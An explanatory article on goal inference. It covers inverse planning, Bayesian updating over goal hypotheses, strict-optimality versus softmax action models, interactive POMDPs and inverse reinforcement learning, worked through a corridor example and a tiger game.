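# Inferring an agent's goals from its actions with optimal-policy models

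## The inference problem and the tools it needs

Goal inference is the task of working out an agent's goal from its actions. For example, an observer might see someone set off down a street and ask where they are going. The agent could also be an animal, a robot or a circle moving across a screen. In each case, the observer cannot observe the goal directly and must infer it from the actions and some knowledge of the surroundings.

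With an optimal-policy model, an observer infers an agent's goal by computing the best way to act for each goal the agent might have, then comparing these predictions with what the agent did. The observer shifts probability toward goals whose predictions fit the actions well and away from those whose predictions fit badly.

Several fields use this idea under different names. Cognitive scientists call it inverse planning, which *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes as a standard model of theory of mind, the human capacity to reason about other people's mental states. Researchers in automated planning call it goal recognition. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) traces its cost-based version to the assumption that agents are rational, so that near-optimal behaviour counts as evidence for a goal. Machine learning researchers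 usually call it inverse reinforcement learning, which *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

Inferring a goal from actions is difficult because many goals fit the same actions. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) begins with a woman who is walking down the street, pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind, or posted a letter and hurried off to her next errand, or she may be taking an erratic route to her original destination. Her movements don't show which explanation is right, so the sensible output is a probability for each.

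### Describing the agent's problem

To compute how an agent would act, the observer needs a formal description of the choice the agent faces. The usual one is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which has four ingredients:

- A state s describes everything about the present situation that bears on what happens next: s ∈ S.
- An action a is something the agent can do: a ∈ A.
- The transition probability is the chance that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′: T(s, a, s′) = P(s′ | s, a).
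- The reward is what an agent with goal g gains by taking a in s, and a cost is a negative reward: R(s, a, g).

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, written π(a | s). Its value is the total reward an agent can expect from state s onward if it follows π:

V(s, g, π) = E[R(s₀, a₀, g) + γR(s₁, a₁, g) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, g) + …], starting from s₀ = s.

The discount factor γ shrinks rewards that arrive later; with γ = 1 every step counts in full. An optimal policy is one whose value no other policy exceeds in any state:

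V(s, g, π*) ≥ V(s, g, π) for every s and every π.

Write V*(s, g) for the value under such a policy. The Q-value then gives the worth of a single action: the expected total reward of taking a now and acting optimally afterwards,

Q(s, a, g) = R(s, a, g) + γ × Σ T(s, a, s′) V*(s′, g), summed over all next states s′.

An optimal policy takes only actions with the highest Q-value in each state. Q-values also rank the other actions and measure how far each falls short of the best, which is important when agents make mistakes.

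### The corridor

A small example shows most of what the method does. An agent starts at cell 0 on a line of numbered cells, and its goal is either A, at −3, or B, at +3. The agent can step left, stay put or step right, and its moves always succeed. Each action gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches its goal and 0 after that, with no discounting.

The set-up is a one-dimensional version of the mazes that Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum used in their experiments. They too penalized standing still, to capture the desire for continual progress. If only movement were penalized, standing still forever would avoid every penalty and so be an optimal policy for every goal.

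Suppose the agent's goal is A. From cell 0 it needs three steps, so V*(0, A) = −3, and from the neighbouring cells V*(−1, A) = −2 and V*(1, A) = −4. Each Q-value is −1 for the action plus the value of the cell it leads to. Stepping left gives −1 − 2 = −3, staying gives −1 − 3 = −4, and stepping right gives −1 − 4 = −5, because the wrong step and the step that undoes it each add −1. Under goal B, the order of the three Q-values reverses.

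| Action at cell 0 | Q-value under goal A | Q-value under goal B |
|---|---|---|
| Left | −3 | −5 |
| Stay | −4 | −4 |
| Right | −5 | −3 |

The Q-values change as the agent moves between the two goals, but the gaps between them stay the same. At any cell x between the goals, an agent heading for A has Q-values of −(x + 3) for left, −(x + 4) for stay and −(x + 5) for right. At cell −1 these are −2, −3 and −4; at cell 2 they are −5, −6 and −7. The value for stay is always 1 lower than the value for left, and the value for right is always 2 lower. For an agent heading for B, the gaps are the same with left and right swapped. So if the observer's rule for predicting actions depends only on the gaps, a step to the left provides the same evidence about the agent's goal at every cell between A and B.

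### Updating on what the agent does

The observer starts from a list of hypotheses. Each is a candidate description of the agent, and in the corridor the list has two entries, "after A" and "after B". Three probabilities attach to a hypothesis h:

- The prior is how probable h was before the agent moved: P(h).
- The likelihood is the probability that h gives to the actions the observer saw: P(actions | h).
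- The posterior is how probable h is in light of those actions: P(h | actions).

Bayes' rule connects them. For actions a₁ to aₙ, taken in states s₁ to sₙ,

P(h | actions) ∝ P(h) × P(a₁ | s₁, h) × P(a₂ | s₂, h) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, h).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To make the posteriors add up to 1, the observer computes the right-hand side for every hypothesis and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

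Suppose, for illustration, that an agent steps towards its goal with probability 0.6, stays put with probability 0.3 and steps away with probability 0.1, and that goals A and B each have a prior probability of 0.5. The agent steps left, towards A and away from B. A's score is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and B's is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the posterior for A is 0.30/0.35, or about 0.86. A second step left raises it to about 0.97. If the agent had stayed put instead, both scores would have been multiplied by 0.3 and the observer would have learned nothing about the goal. The result also depends on the prior. If A had started at 0.1, one step left would have raised it only to 0.4.

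In a real application, the observer derives the probability of each action given each goal from the Q-values, for instance through a softmax policy, in which an action's probability grows exponentially with its Q-value. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum point out that earlier probabilistic systems either assumed these probabilities were already known or estimated them from large collections of recorded behaviour. By contrast, an observer who can solve the agent's planning problem can predict its actions in a place where nobody has watched it before.

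The update rests on four assumptions, and none of them is innocent.

The observer knows which actions are open to the agent, where they lead and what they cost. The transition probabilities are therefore the same under every hypothesis, so they cancel and do not appear in the product. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum concede that they gave their models the agent's cost function and dynamics, but told the human participants neither. Chen and colleagues add that experimenters usually supply the list of possible actions as well, although people in daily life have to work it out. The list can change what the observer infers. An observer who sees two people share one burrito at a food truck may suspect that they are close, but has much less reason to if the truck had only one burrito left.

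The observer also sees the actions. In the corridor, each change of cell, or lack of one, reveals the action. For cases where the observer sees only positions, *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007) sums over all the actions that could have led from one position to the next.

A third assumption is that the hypothesis stays fixed while the observer watches. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) assume that the agent's policy is stationary, meaning that it does not vary with time or with what happened on earlier steps. This lets them multiply the action probabilities together as if each action were a separate piece of evidence. If the agent changes its goal partway through, the assumption fails, and the observer needs hypotheses in which goals can change.

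Finally, someone has to write the list of hypotheses, and Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among them. If an agent in the corridor is walking to a door at cell −2 and that goal isn't on the list, the probability assigned to "after A" will keep rising for as long as the agent keeps walking.

### Goal, policy and full model

An agent's goal is what it wants, and in an MDP the reward function expresses it. Its policy is the rule by which it acts. A full model of the agent includes its goal, beliefs and abilities, and anything else that shapes its choices.

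"Step left at every cell" is a policy that serves goal A only because A is on the left. If the two goals swap places, an agent that still wants A will walk right. Inferring goals is more useful in practice than just recording habits because, as Ramachandran and Amir note, someone who knows the reward function can compute a new policy when the environment changes. Infants seem to draw a similar distinction. *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) describes an experiment by Amanda Woodward in which babies repeatedly watched a hand reach for one of two toys. Woodward then swapped the toys. The babies looked longer when the hand went to the old place and took the other toy than when it went to the new place for the same toy, and psychologists take longer looking as a sign of surprise.

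A goal alone does not determine a policy, so a full model of the agent is needed. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) lists what else the model must include. It defines an agent's "type" as its belief about the state of the world, the actions it can take and their effects, the observations it can make and how these depend on the state, its rewards, and its criterion for adding up rewards over time. In the paper's example, a prize lies behind one door and a tiger behind another. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, opening the tiger's door gives −100, and listening for a growl gives −1. Two players with these same rewards can act differently, because one who knows where the tiger is opens the other door, while one who has no idea listens first.

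Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi use "model" even more broadly, to mean any computable rule that maps a history of observations to probabilities for actions. Their definition covers agents with no goal, such as one that picks every action with equal probability.

In the corridor, "after A" is shorthand for the hypothesis that the agent wants A, knows that A is at −3, can make all three moves and plans competently. An agent that wants A but wrongly believes it is at +3 will walk right, just as a well-informed agent that wants B would. An observer who considers only the two short hypotheses will therefore infer the wrong goal.

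### Where the rationality principle comes from

Inferring goals from actions depends on the expectation that agents choose good means to their ends. The philosopher Daniel Dennett turned that expectation into an explicit method of prediction, which he called the intentional stance. His example in *Intentional Systems* (1971) is a chess computer too complicated for anyone to predict from its program or wiring. An opponent does best to work out the most rational move, given the goals of chess, the constraints of the rules and position, and the information the machine has. In the procedure described in *True Believers* (1981), the predictor treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in light of those beliefs. The predictor starts by assuming perfect rationality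 and revises that assumption downward as circumstances dictate.

Psychologists then found signs of the same expectation in infants who cannot yet talk. Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, showed one-year-olds an animation in which a small circle repeatedly jumped over a rectangular obstacle to reach a large circle. They then removed the obstacle. The infants looked longer when the small circle made its familiar jump than when it took a straight path they had never seen. The control condition makes the result persuasive. In that version, the rectangle stood behind the small circle from the start, so the jump was never necessary. *What should a robot learn from an infant?* (Gergely, 2003) reports that infants who saw it looked equally at both endings.

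A later study tested goal inference more directly, because the infants never saw the goal achieved. Csibra describes an animation in which a large ball follows a small one. The small ball slips through a gap, the large ball goes around, and both leave the screen. When the experimenters widened the gap, 12-month-olds looked longer if the large ball still took the detour. When the experimenters revealed where the balls had gone, and the small ball stopped there, the infants looked longer if the large ball continued past it. The infants had apparently inferred from the route and the obstacles that the large ball was trying to catch the small one.

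Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, called the underlying rule the principle of rational action. Under this principle, a goal explains an action if and only if the action is the most justifiable one available towards that goal within the constraints of reality. They argued that infants can apply the principle without attributing any beliefs, by perceiving the constraints directly from the scene, but acknowledged that their experiments could not rule out that infants also attribute mental states.

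Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum presented the first Bayesian version in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), aiming to account for several of the infant findings and new judgments from adults. In their 2009 paper, Baker and colleagues describe inverse planning as the principle of rationality run in reverse, much as vision scientists describe seeing as graphics run backwards from the image to the scene. They also loosened the principle by having agents choose the best action only with some probability, whereas Csibra and Gergely's rule accepts only the most justifiable action.

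## Assuming the agent is perfectly optimal

The simplest way to turn Q-values into probabilities is to assume that the agent never makes a mistake. For each hypothesis, the observer finds the actions with the highest Q-value, shares all the probability equally among them and gives every other action zero. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi use this strict-optimality rule in their framework for planning among other agents. If OPT(θ) is the set of optimal actions for an agent of type θ, and |OPT(θ)| is the number of actions in the set, then

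Pr(a | θ) = 1/|OPT(θ)| if a is in OPT(θ), and 0 if it is not.

In the corridor, stepping left is the only optimal action under goal A, so it has probability 1, while staying and stepping right have probability 0. Under goal B, stepping right has probability 1 and the other two actions have probability 0. These probabilities don't depend on the size of the gaps between Q-values, so the observer treats staying and stepping right as equally impossible for an agent heading for A.

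### Interactive POMDPs

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi wanted an agent that could act well alongside others whose beliefs and rewards it does not know. They started from the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent cannot see the state directly. The agent receives observations that depend on the state, keeps a probability for each possible state (its belief), and picks the action with the highest expected total reward given that belief. An ordinary POMDP can represent a second agent only as random noise in the environment. The noise has fixed probabilities, so the first agent learns nothing about the second however long they interact.

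An interactive POMDP adds a model of the other agent to the state, so the observer, who also acts in this framework, assigns probabilities to pairs of a physical state s and a model. An intentional model treats the other agent as rational. It consists of a type, and the strict-optimality rule gives the agent's action probabilities. A subintentional model is any simpler rule for producing actions, such as a finite state controller, which moves between a few internal states as observations come in.

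Assuming that no one can directly observe or change another agent's model keeps the mathematics manageable. The observer can then influence what the agent believes only by changing something the agent can perceive.

Suppose the observer takes action u and then perceives o. Its new probability for the physical state s′ and the type θ′ is

b′(s′, θ′) ∝ Σ b(s, θ) × Σ Pr(a | θ) × T(s, u, a, s′) × O₁(s′, u, a, o) × Σ O₂(s′, u, a, ω) × τ(θ, a, ω, θ′).

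The first sum runs over the earlier states s and types θ, the second over the agent's possible actions a, and the third over the observations ω that the agent might have received. The terms are:

- b(s, θ) is the observer's belief before the step.
- Pr(a | θ) is the probability that an agent of type θ takes action a, from the strict-optimality rule.
- T(s, u, a, s′) is the probability that the two actions together lead from s to s′.
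- O₁(s′, u, a, o) is the probability of what the observer perceived.
- O₂(s′, u, a, ω) is the probability that the agent perceived ω.
- τ(θ, a, ω, θ′) is 1 if an agent of type θ that did a and perceived ω would end up with the beliefs in θ′, and 0 otherwise.

The first sum includes only types that share everything with θ′ except their beliefs, so the agent's rewards and abilities stay fixed within a hypothesis while its beliefs change. For a subintentional model, the model's own action probabilities replace Pr(a | θ), and the observer adds ω to the model's record of past observations instead of updating a belief.

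In the corridor, the observer sees every action and does not interfere, and the agent always knows which cell it is in. Everything except b and Pr(a | θ) is therefore the same for both goals, which leaves the prior times the likelihood, as in the ordinary form of Bayes' rule.

The full formula is needed when the agent's beliefs also change. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate this with a two-player version of their tiger game, in which opening either door places the tiger behind a random door for the next turn. A player who listens hears the growl from the correct side 85% of the time, and also hears creaks that show, with 90% accuracy, whether the other player has opened a door.

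Suppose the observer thinks the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, and knows that the agent thinks the same. The observer solves the agent's decision problem and finds that listening is the only optimal action, so it predicts listening with probability 1. After listening, the agent will put the probability that the tiger is on the left at either 0.85 or 0.15, depending on what it hears. The observer doesn't know what the agent heard, so it assigns probability 0.425 to each of the two cases where the agent heard correctly and 0.075 to each of the two where it misheard. The observer then hears a growl from the left and no creak. It raises its probability that the tiger is on the left to 0.85, and its probability that the agent also thinks the left is more likely to 0.745.

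Tracking the agent's beliefs sharpens the observer's predictions. In a three-turn game, an observer that starts with no idea what the agent believes assigns probability 0.966 to the agent listening next after seeing one turn. An ordinary POMDP that treats the agent as noise keeps that probability at 0.8 throughout.

### Beliefs about beliefs

The agent may be modelling the observer too, in which case its type includes beliefs about the observer's beliefs, and so on without end. Nobody can compute this infinite nesting exactly, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi cut it off at a chosen depth and build up from level 0. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical state and treats other agents as noise. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the physical state and level-0 models, a level-2 agent has beliefs about models up to level 1, and so on. In the tiger example, the observer is at level 1 and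 the agent at level 0.

To solve the observer's problem at level 2, one first solves the level-0 models, then uses their predicted actions to solve the level-1 models, and then uses the level-1 predictions to solve the observer's problem. With M models at each level, a problem at level l requires solving on the order of M^l POMDPs, so a level-3 problem with ten models per level requires about a thousand.

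The list of models also grows as the game goes on, because each observation the agent might have received leads to a different belief. *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (Zeng and Doshi, 2014) keeps the strict-optimality rule in a graphical version of the framework and shortens the list by merging models that predict identical behaviour. Merging them does not worsen the observer's choice of actions, since the agent affects that choice only through its behaviour.

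### Inference by elimination

Under the strict-optimality rule, the observer rules out every hypothesis under which an observed action was not optimal. Suppose goals A and B each have a prior of 0.5, and an optimal agent would always step left under A and never under B. If the agent steps left, the score for A is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and the score for B is 0.5 × 0 = 0, so the posterior for A is 1. It would also be 1 if the prior for A were 0.01 or any other nonzero value. Further steps to the left don't change the posterior, because it is already 1.

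An observer can also rule out hypotheses about the agent's beliefs. On the last turn of the tiger game, if the agent believes the tiger is on the left with probability p, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 10p − 100(1 − p). Listening has a reward of −1, so opening that door is optimal only if p is at least 0.9. An observer who saw the agent open it could rule out every hypothesis with a lower p.

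In automated planning, Ramírez and Geffner (2009) arrived at a similar method in *Plan Recognition as Planning*. They keep a goal only if at least one optimal plan for it contains the observed actions in the order they occurred. To test this, they check whether requiring those actions raises the minimum cost of a plan for that goal. In the corridor, the shortest route from cell 0 to A takes three steps, while the shortest route that includes a step to the right takes five, so a step to the right eliminates A.

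In one example, six lettered blocks stand in a tower, and the agent wants to build a tower that spells "year", "yeast" or "tray". The observer sees it lift T off A, then lift R off E, and later pick T up from the table. The shortest plan for each word takes 14 actions. Only "tray" has a 14-action plan that includes all three observed moves, so it is the only one of the three goals that an optimal agent could have. The observer can infer this without seeing the other moves.

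### Ties between optimal actions

Several actions can be equally good. On the last turn of the tiger game, an agent whose p is exactly 0.9 is indifferent between listening and opening the right-hand door, so the strict-optimality rule gives each a probability of 1/2.

Ties between optimal actions can let the observer favour one remaining hypothesis over another. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) gives an example in which an agent on a grid can move only horizontally or vertically. It has three possible goals, one directly above it, one above and to the left, and one above and to the right. Its first move is up. If the goal is directly above, up is the only optimal move and has probability 1. For either of the other goals, up ties with a sideways move and has probability 1/2. With equal priors, the posteriors are 1/2 for the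 goal directly above and 1/4 for each of the others. The 2009 method would keep all three goals without ranking them, a limitation that Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge.

The equal split is a convention that optimality does not require. Suppose a goal is two cells to the right and one cell up. Only one of the three shortest routes begins with a move up, but the strict-optimality rule gives that move a probability of 1/2. An agent that always goes sideways first is also perfectly optimal. If the observer does not know how the agent breaks ties, the posteriors among the remaining goals depend partly on this convention.

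### Constraints on the reward

So far, the observer has chosen from a short list of goals. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell ask which reward functions, out of all possible ones, would make an observed policy optimal. The logic is still elimination, but it now produces a set of inequalities. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture, derives them for rewards that depend only on the state. The agent's chosen action a₁ is optimal in state s exactly when, for every other action a,

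Σ P(s′ | s, a₁) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where V is the value of the agent's policy and each sum runs over the next states s′. Each inequality rules out some reward functions and says nothing about which of the rest is more likely.

For example, in a variant of the corridor, the agent may finish at either goal and receives a prize of r_A at A or r_B at B, but the observer does not know the size of the prizes. Each step still subtracts 1 from the agent's total reward. From cell 0 both goals are three steps away, so going left is optimal only if r_A − 3 ≥ r_B − 3, which means r_A ≥ r_B. From cell −1, going left is optimal only if r_A − 2 ≥ r_B − 4. That is a weaker condition, so the observer learns nothing new from the second step.

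*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) proves that the set of possible rewards never grows as an observer adds demonstrations. The result requires only that each demonstrator come within a stated distance of optimal, and perfect optimality is the case where that distance is zero. Even in that case, many rewards usually remain possible, including one that is the same everywhere and so makes every action optimal.

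### Left, left, right

Now suppose the agent in the original corridor takes two steps left and then one step right. The observer starts with probabilities of 0.5 for A and 0.5 for B.

| Cell | Action | Probability under A | Probability under B | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −1 | Left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −2 | Right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first step eliminated B and the third eliminated A. Both scores are now zero, so each posterior is 0/0, which is undefined. A zero at any step makes the whole product zero, and no later action can undo it, even if the agent turns round again and walks straight to A.

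With unknown prizes, the same walk produces a contradiction. From cell −2, A is one step away and B is five, so going right is optimal only if r_B − 5 ≥ r_A − 1. Prize B would then have to exceed prize A by at least 4, but the first step implies that B is no larger than A.

Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 paper gives a less artificial case. An agent starts at the bottom of an 11-by-11 grid with six possible goals and walks to one of them, but not by a shortest route. No optimal plan for any goal fits the path, so the strict method eliminates all six, including the one the agent reached.

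Zero probabilities can cause three different problems, and they call for different responses.

First, one slip eliminates the true hypothesis while a false one remains. Suppose the agent wants A but moves right by mistake on its first move. The posterior is now 0 for A and 1 for B. It is still well defined, so the observer gets no warning. More data makes this worse. If an agent makes a non-optimal move 2% of the time, independently at each step, the true hypothesis has about a 36% chance of remaining after 50 actions and about a 13% chance after 100.

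The actions can also eliminate every hypothesis, as they do in left, left, right. The observer then learns that something was wrong with its assumptions, but the strict-optimality rule discards useful information by giving both hypotheses a score of zero. The sequence contains only one mistake for an agent that wanted A, but two for an agent that wanted B. Repairing the update therefore requires some measure of how badly each hypothesis fits the actions.

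The remaining problem is that the observer may give the true hypothesis a prior of zero, usually by leaving it off the list. This causes errors even if the agent makes no mistakes. Suppose the agent is walking to an unlisted door at cell −2. After one step, the observer is certain of A. When the agent reaches the door and stays there, which is optimal for neither listed goal, both scores become zero. An observer who stopped watching one step earlier would have remained certain of A. Allowing for slips does not solve this problem, because a prior of zero multiplied by any likelihood is still zero.

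In interactive POMDPs, the observer inevitably leaves out some models of the other agent. *Active Deception using Factored Interactive POMDPs to Recognize Cyber Attacker's Intent* (2020) notes that researchers typically restrict the observer to a finite set of models, although there are infinitely many possible types of agent. Limiting the depth of nested beliefs also excludes some agents. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi warn that an observer limited to one level may fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent, and they leave open how to choose priors so that the observer's beliefs converge on the right model.

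### When the strict-optimality rule is reasonable

The strict-optimality rule suits an agent that computes optimal plans, such as planning software, provided that the observer knows the same costs and map as the agent. If the observer has the cost of one corridor wrong, a perfect planner can appear to make a mistake.

The assumption can also serve as an approximation when mistakes greatly reduce the reward and the agent has time to avoid them. In the tiger game, opening a door at random has an expected reward of −45, against −1 for listening, so even a fairly careless player will seldom do it. The approximation is less suitable in the corridor, where staying put for one turn reduces the reward by only 1 and an agent might do so for many reasons.

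Noise in the observer's perception also makes the rule less brittle. Suppose the observer in the tiger game is certain that the agent will listen, and then hears a creak. If it had seen a door open, the update would be 0/0. But the observer sometimes hears a creak when nobody has opened a door, so the creak has a positive probability and the update is defined. The observer concludes that it misheard, and ends up with exactly the beliefs it would have had after silence. If the agent did open a door, the observer avoids dividing by zero but misses the evidence from that action.

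## Turning values into action probabilities

Unlike the strict-optimality rule, a softmax policy takes account of how far each action falls short of the best one. Every action gets some probability, which grows exponentially with its Q-value:

π(a | s, g) = exp(β × Q(s, a, g)) / Z(s, g), where Z(s, g) = Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′, g)), summed over all actions a′ available in s.

Here exp(x) means e to the power x, where e is about 2.718. The normaliser Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the rationality parameter β sets how strongly the agent favours better actions.

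In the corridor, an agent at cell 0 heading for A has Q-values of −3 for left, −4 for stay and −5 for right. At β = 1 their exponentials are 0.0498, 0.0183 and 0.0067, which add up to 0.0748. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Under goal B, the probabilities of left and right swap.

If both goals have a prior probability of 0.5 and the agent steps left, the posterior for A is 0.665/(0.665 + 0.090), or 0.881. Each step left multiplies the odds of A over B by e², about 7.4, and each step right divides them by the same number. A second step left raises the posterior for A to 0.982, and a step right after that brings it back to 0.881. The strict-optimality rule gave 0/0 for the same walk.

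### What β does

| β | Left, under A | Stay, under A | Right, under A | Posterior for A after one step left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 | 0.731 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.881 |
| 2 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.982 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 |

At β = 0 the agent acts at random, and the observer learns nothing from its actions. As β grows, probability concentrates on the best action. As β approaches infinity, the softmax policy becomes the strict-optimality rule, which splits probability equally between tied actions. Every action has a nonzero probability at any finite β, but at β = 5 taking a single step away from the goal has a probability of only 1 in 20,000.

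Adding a constant c to every Q-value in a state doesn't change the action probabilities, because it multiplies each exponential and the normaliser by the same factor, exp(βc), which cancels. The probabilities depend only on the differences between Q-values, so a step left provides the same evidence about the agent's goal at every cell between the goals.

Doubling all the rewards doubles the Q-values, which has the same effect as doubling β. If each action in the corridor had a reward of −2 instead of −1, an agent with β = 1 would step towards its goal with probability 0.867. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, points out that one can therefore infer only the product of β and the reward scale from choices, and that a claim about the right β is meaningless until someone fixes that scale. For example, *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) cites behavioural studies that put β between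 4 and 16 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. Its users typically value the service at around 0.005 dollars, so the same range becomes 800 to 3,200 when rewards are in dollars.

### Why an exponential?

Plenty of other formulas would favour better actions without ruling out worse ones. Researchers have defended this one in several ways.

The oldest defence of the softmax comes from the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) describes his choice axiom, under which each option has a positive desirability and is chosen with probability equal to its share of the total. The odds between two options therefore don't depend on which other options are available, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Deriving a softmax also requires assuming that desirability is the exponential of the reward, because the axiom doesn't define how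 the two are related.

Pitis derives the exponential from the stricter condition that the odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their Q-values. Let ψ(d) be the odds when the difference is d. The odds of left against right must equal the odds of left against stay times the odds of stay against right. In the corridor that means ψ(2) = ψ(1) × ψ(1), and in general ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂). If better actions must also be more probable, the only solutions are ψ(d) = exp(βd) with β above zero. The proof needs at least three actions, because with only left and right, many other curves would satisfy the condition.

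A real agent may not meet the condition, even if it is sensible. Pitis describes an agent that is unsure what its options are worth, so it draws a guess for each and takes the option with the highest guess. Option a is worth 2 or 5 and option b is worth 0 or 4, with each value equally likely. When only these two are available, the agent picks a three times as often as b. If it can also take option c, worth exactly 3, it picks a only twice as often as b, because it now picks c instead of a when it guesses 2 for a and 0 for b. An observer can test for this by checking whether the odds between two actions change when other actions become available.

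Economists derive the same formula from random utility models, in which the agent adds a random term to each Q-value and takes the action with the highest total. If the random terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail) whose spread is proportional to 1/β, the choice probabilities are exactly softmax. Daniel McFadden developed such models in econometrics. Pitis also reports a 1977 proof by John Yellott that, with three or more options and independent noise from a single distribution, only Gumbel noise satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. At β = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.28, which is larger than the gap of 1 between stepping towards the goal and staying put. This is why the agent stays put so often.

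A softmax policy can perfectly fit an agent that never makes a mistake, because the random terms need not be errors. In the economic models that *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes, the agent knows the random terms and acts optimally given them. The softmax appears only because the observer can't see these terms and averages over them.

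The method's weak point is that it treats an agent's deviations from the optimal policy as independent. Suppose an agent heading for B first walks a few cells left, toward A, because the sun is shining there. These steps all have the same cause, but the observer multiplies their probabilities as if each were a separate accident, and so becomes far too confident that the goal is A.

The third defence, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues brought to inverse reinforcement learning, is based on the principle of maximum entropy. The entropy of a policy, H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a), measures how spread out its probabilities are. With three actions, entropy ranges from 0, when one action is certain, to log 3, about 1.10, when all are equally likely. Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the method as searching for a policy that matches the expert's average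 behaviour on a chosen set of features. Under the principle, the observer uses the matching policy with the most entropy, to avoid assuming more pattern in the behaviour than is needed to fit the data.

An agent that maximizes its average Q-value plus H(π)/β, where H(π) is the policy's Shannon entropy, would also follow a softmax policy. But this result depends on using Shannon entropy to measure the policy's spread. Pitis compares a family of measures and finds that only Shannon entropy satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. One of the others, sparsemax, assigns some poor actions zero probability, which would bring back the zero-probability problem.

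Pitis takes the agreement between these arguments as evidence that the softmax form is important. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because several of the arguments rely on some form of independence of irrelevant alternatives. None of them gives a value for β.

### Soft values

A softmax over Q-values is odd because Q-values are calculated as if the agent will act optimally after the current step, but a softmax agent will go on taking poor actions.

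The maximum-entropy policy for a sequence of decisions uses a different set of values, which take the later randomness into account:

V_soft(s) = (1/β) × log Σ exp(β × Q_soft(s, a)), summed over actions a,

Q_soft(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s, a, s′) V_soft(s′), summed over next states s′.

The policy is then π(a | s) = exp(β × (Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s))). Levine, Koltun and Popović use this form with β = 1 in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likens the equations to value iteration, the standard way of computing optimal values, but with a "soft" maximum in place of the usual one. The soft maximum is never lower than the true maximum and exceeds it by at most log(number of actions)/β. The excess is largest when many actions are equally good, so a state with several good options is worth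 more than a state with only one.

A softmax over optimal Q-values and a maximum-entropy policy can make quite different predictions. For example, an agent might reach a fork where one route to the goal begins on the left and four begin on the right. All five yield the same total reward, and the agent has no other options. The optimal Q-values of left and right are equal, so the softmax gives each a probability of 1/2. The maximum-entropy policy gives each complete route the same probability, so the agent goes right with probability 4/5.

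In the corridor the difference is usually small. At β = 2, on a line that is infinite in both directions, the soft value of cell 0 under goal A is −2.74 instead of −3. The probabilities of left, stay and right become 0.843, 0.135 and 0.022, and one step left raises the probability of goal A to 0.975 instead of 0.982.

At β = 1, however, the equations for the soft values have no finite solution. An agent that picks among three actions at random gets an entropy bonus of log 3, about 1.10, at each step. This exceeds the step penalty of 1, so the agent would gain by wandering forever. On the endless line this happens whenever β is below log 3. Pitis proves a related result for problems in which some actions have a discount factor above 1. In his example, the soft equations have no solution when β is below about 0.38, even though the best policy has a finite value.

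*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) offers a reason to model an agent this way: an agent of limited ability is less likely to solve a problem with a strategy that is very sensitive to mistakes. The prediction of 4/5 is sensible if the four routes on the right give the agent four chances to recover from a wrong turn, but not if they differ only in which side of a lamp post the agent passes.

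### Inferring a whole reward function

With two goals, an observer can do every calculation by hand. Ramachandran and Amir wanted to infer a reward for every state, which gives infinitely many hypotheses. In their Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, a hypothesis R is a list of numbers, one per state, and the likelihood of each observed action is

P(a | s, R) = exp(α × Q*(s, a, R)) / Z(s, R),

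where Q* is the optimal Q-value under R. Their α is the rationality parameter under another name, and they describe it as the observer's confidence in the agent's ability to choose good actions.

The prior can include general knowledge about rewards. A uniform prior suits an observer who knows only the range of the rewards. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior that peaks at zero when most states probably have rewards near zero. For planning problems, in which a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones, they suggest a prior with peaks at both ends of the range.

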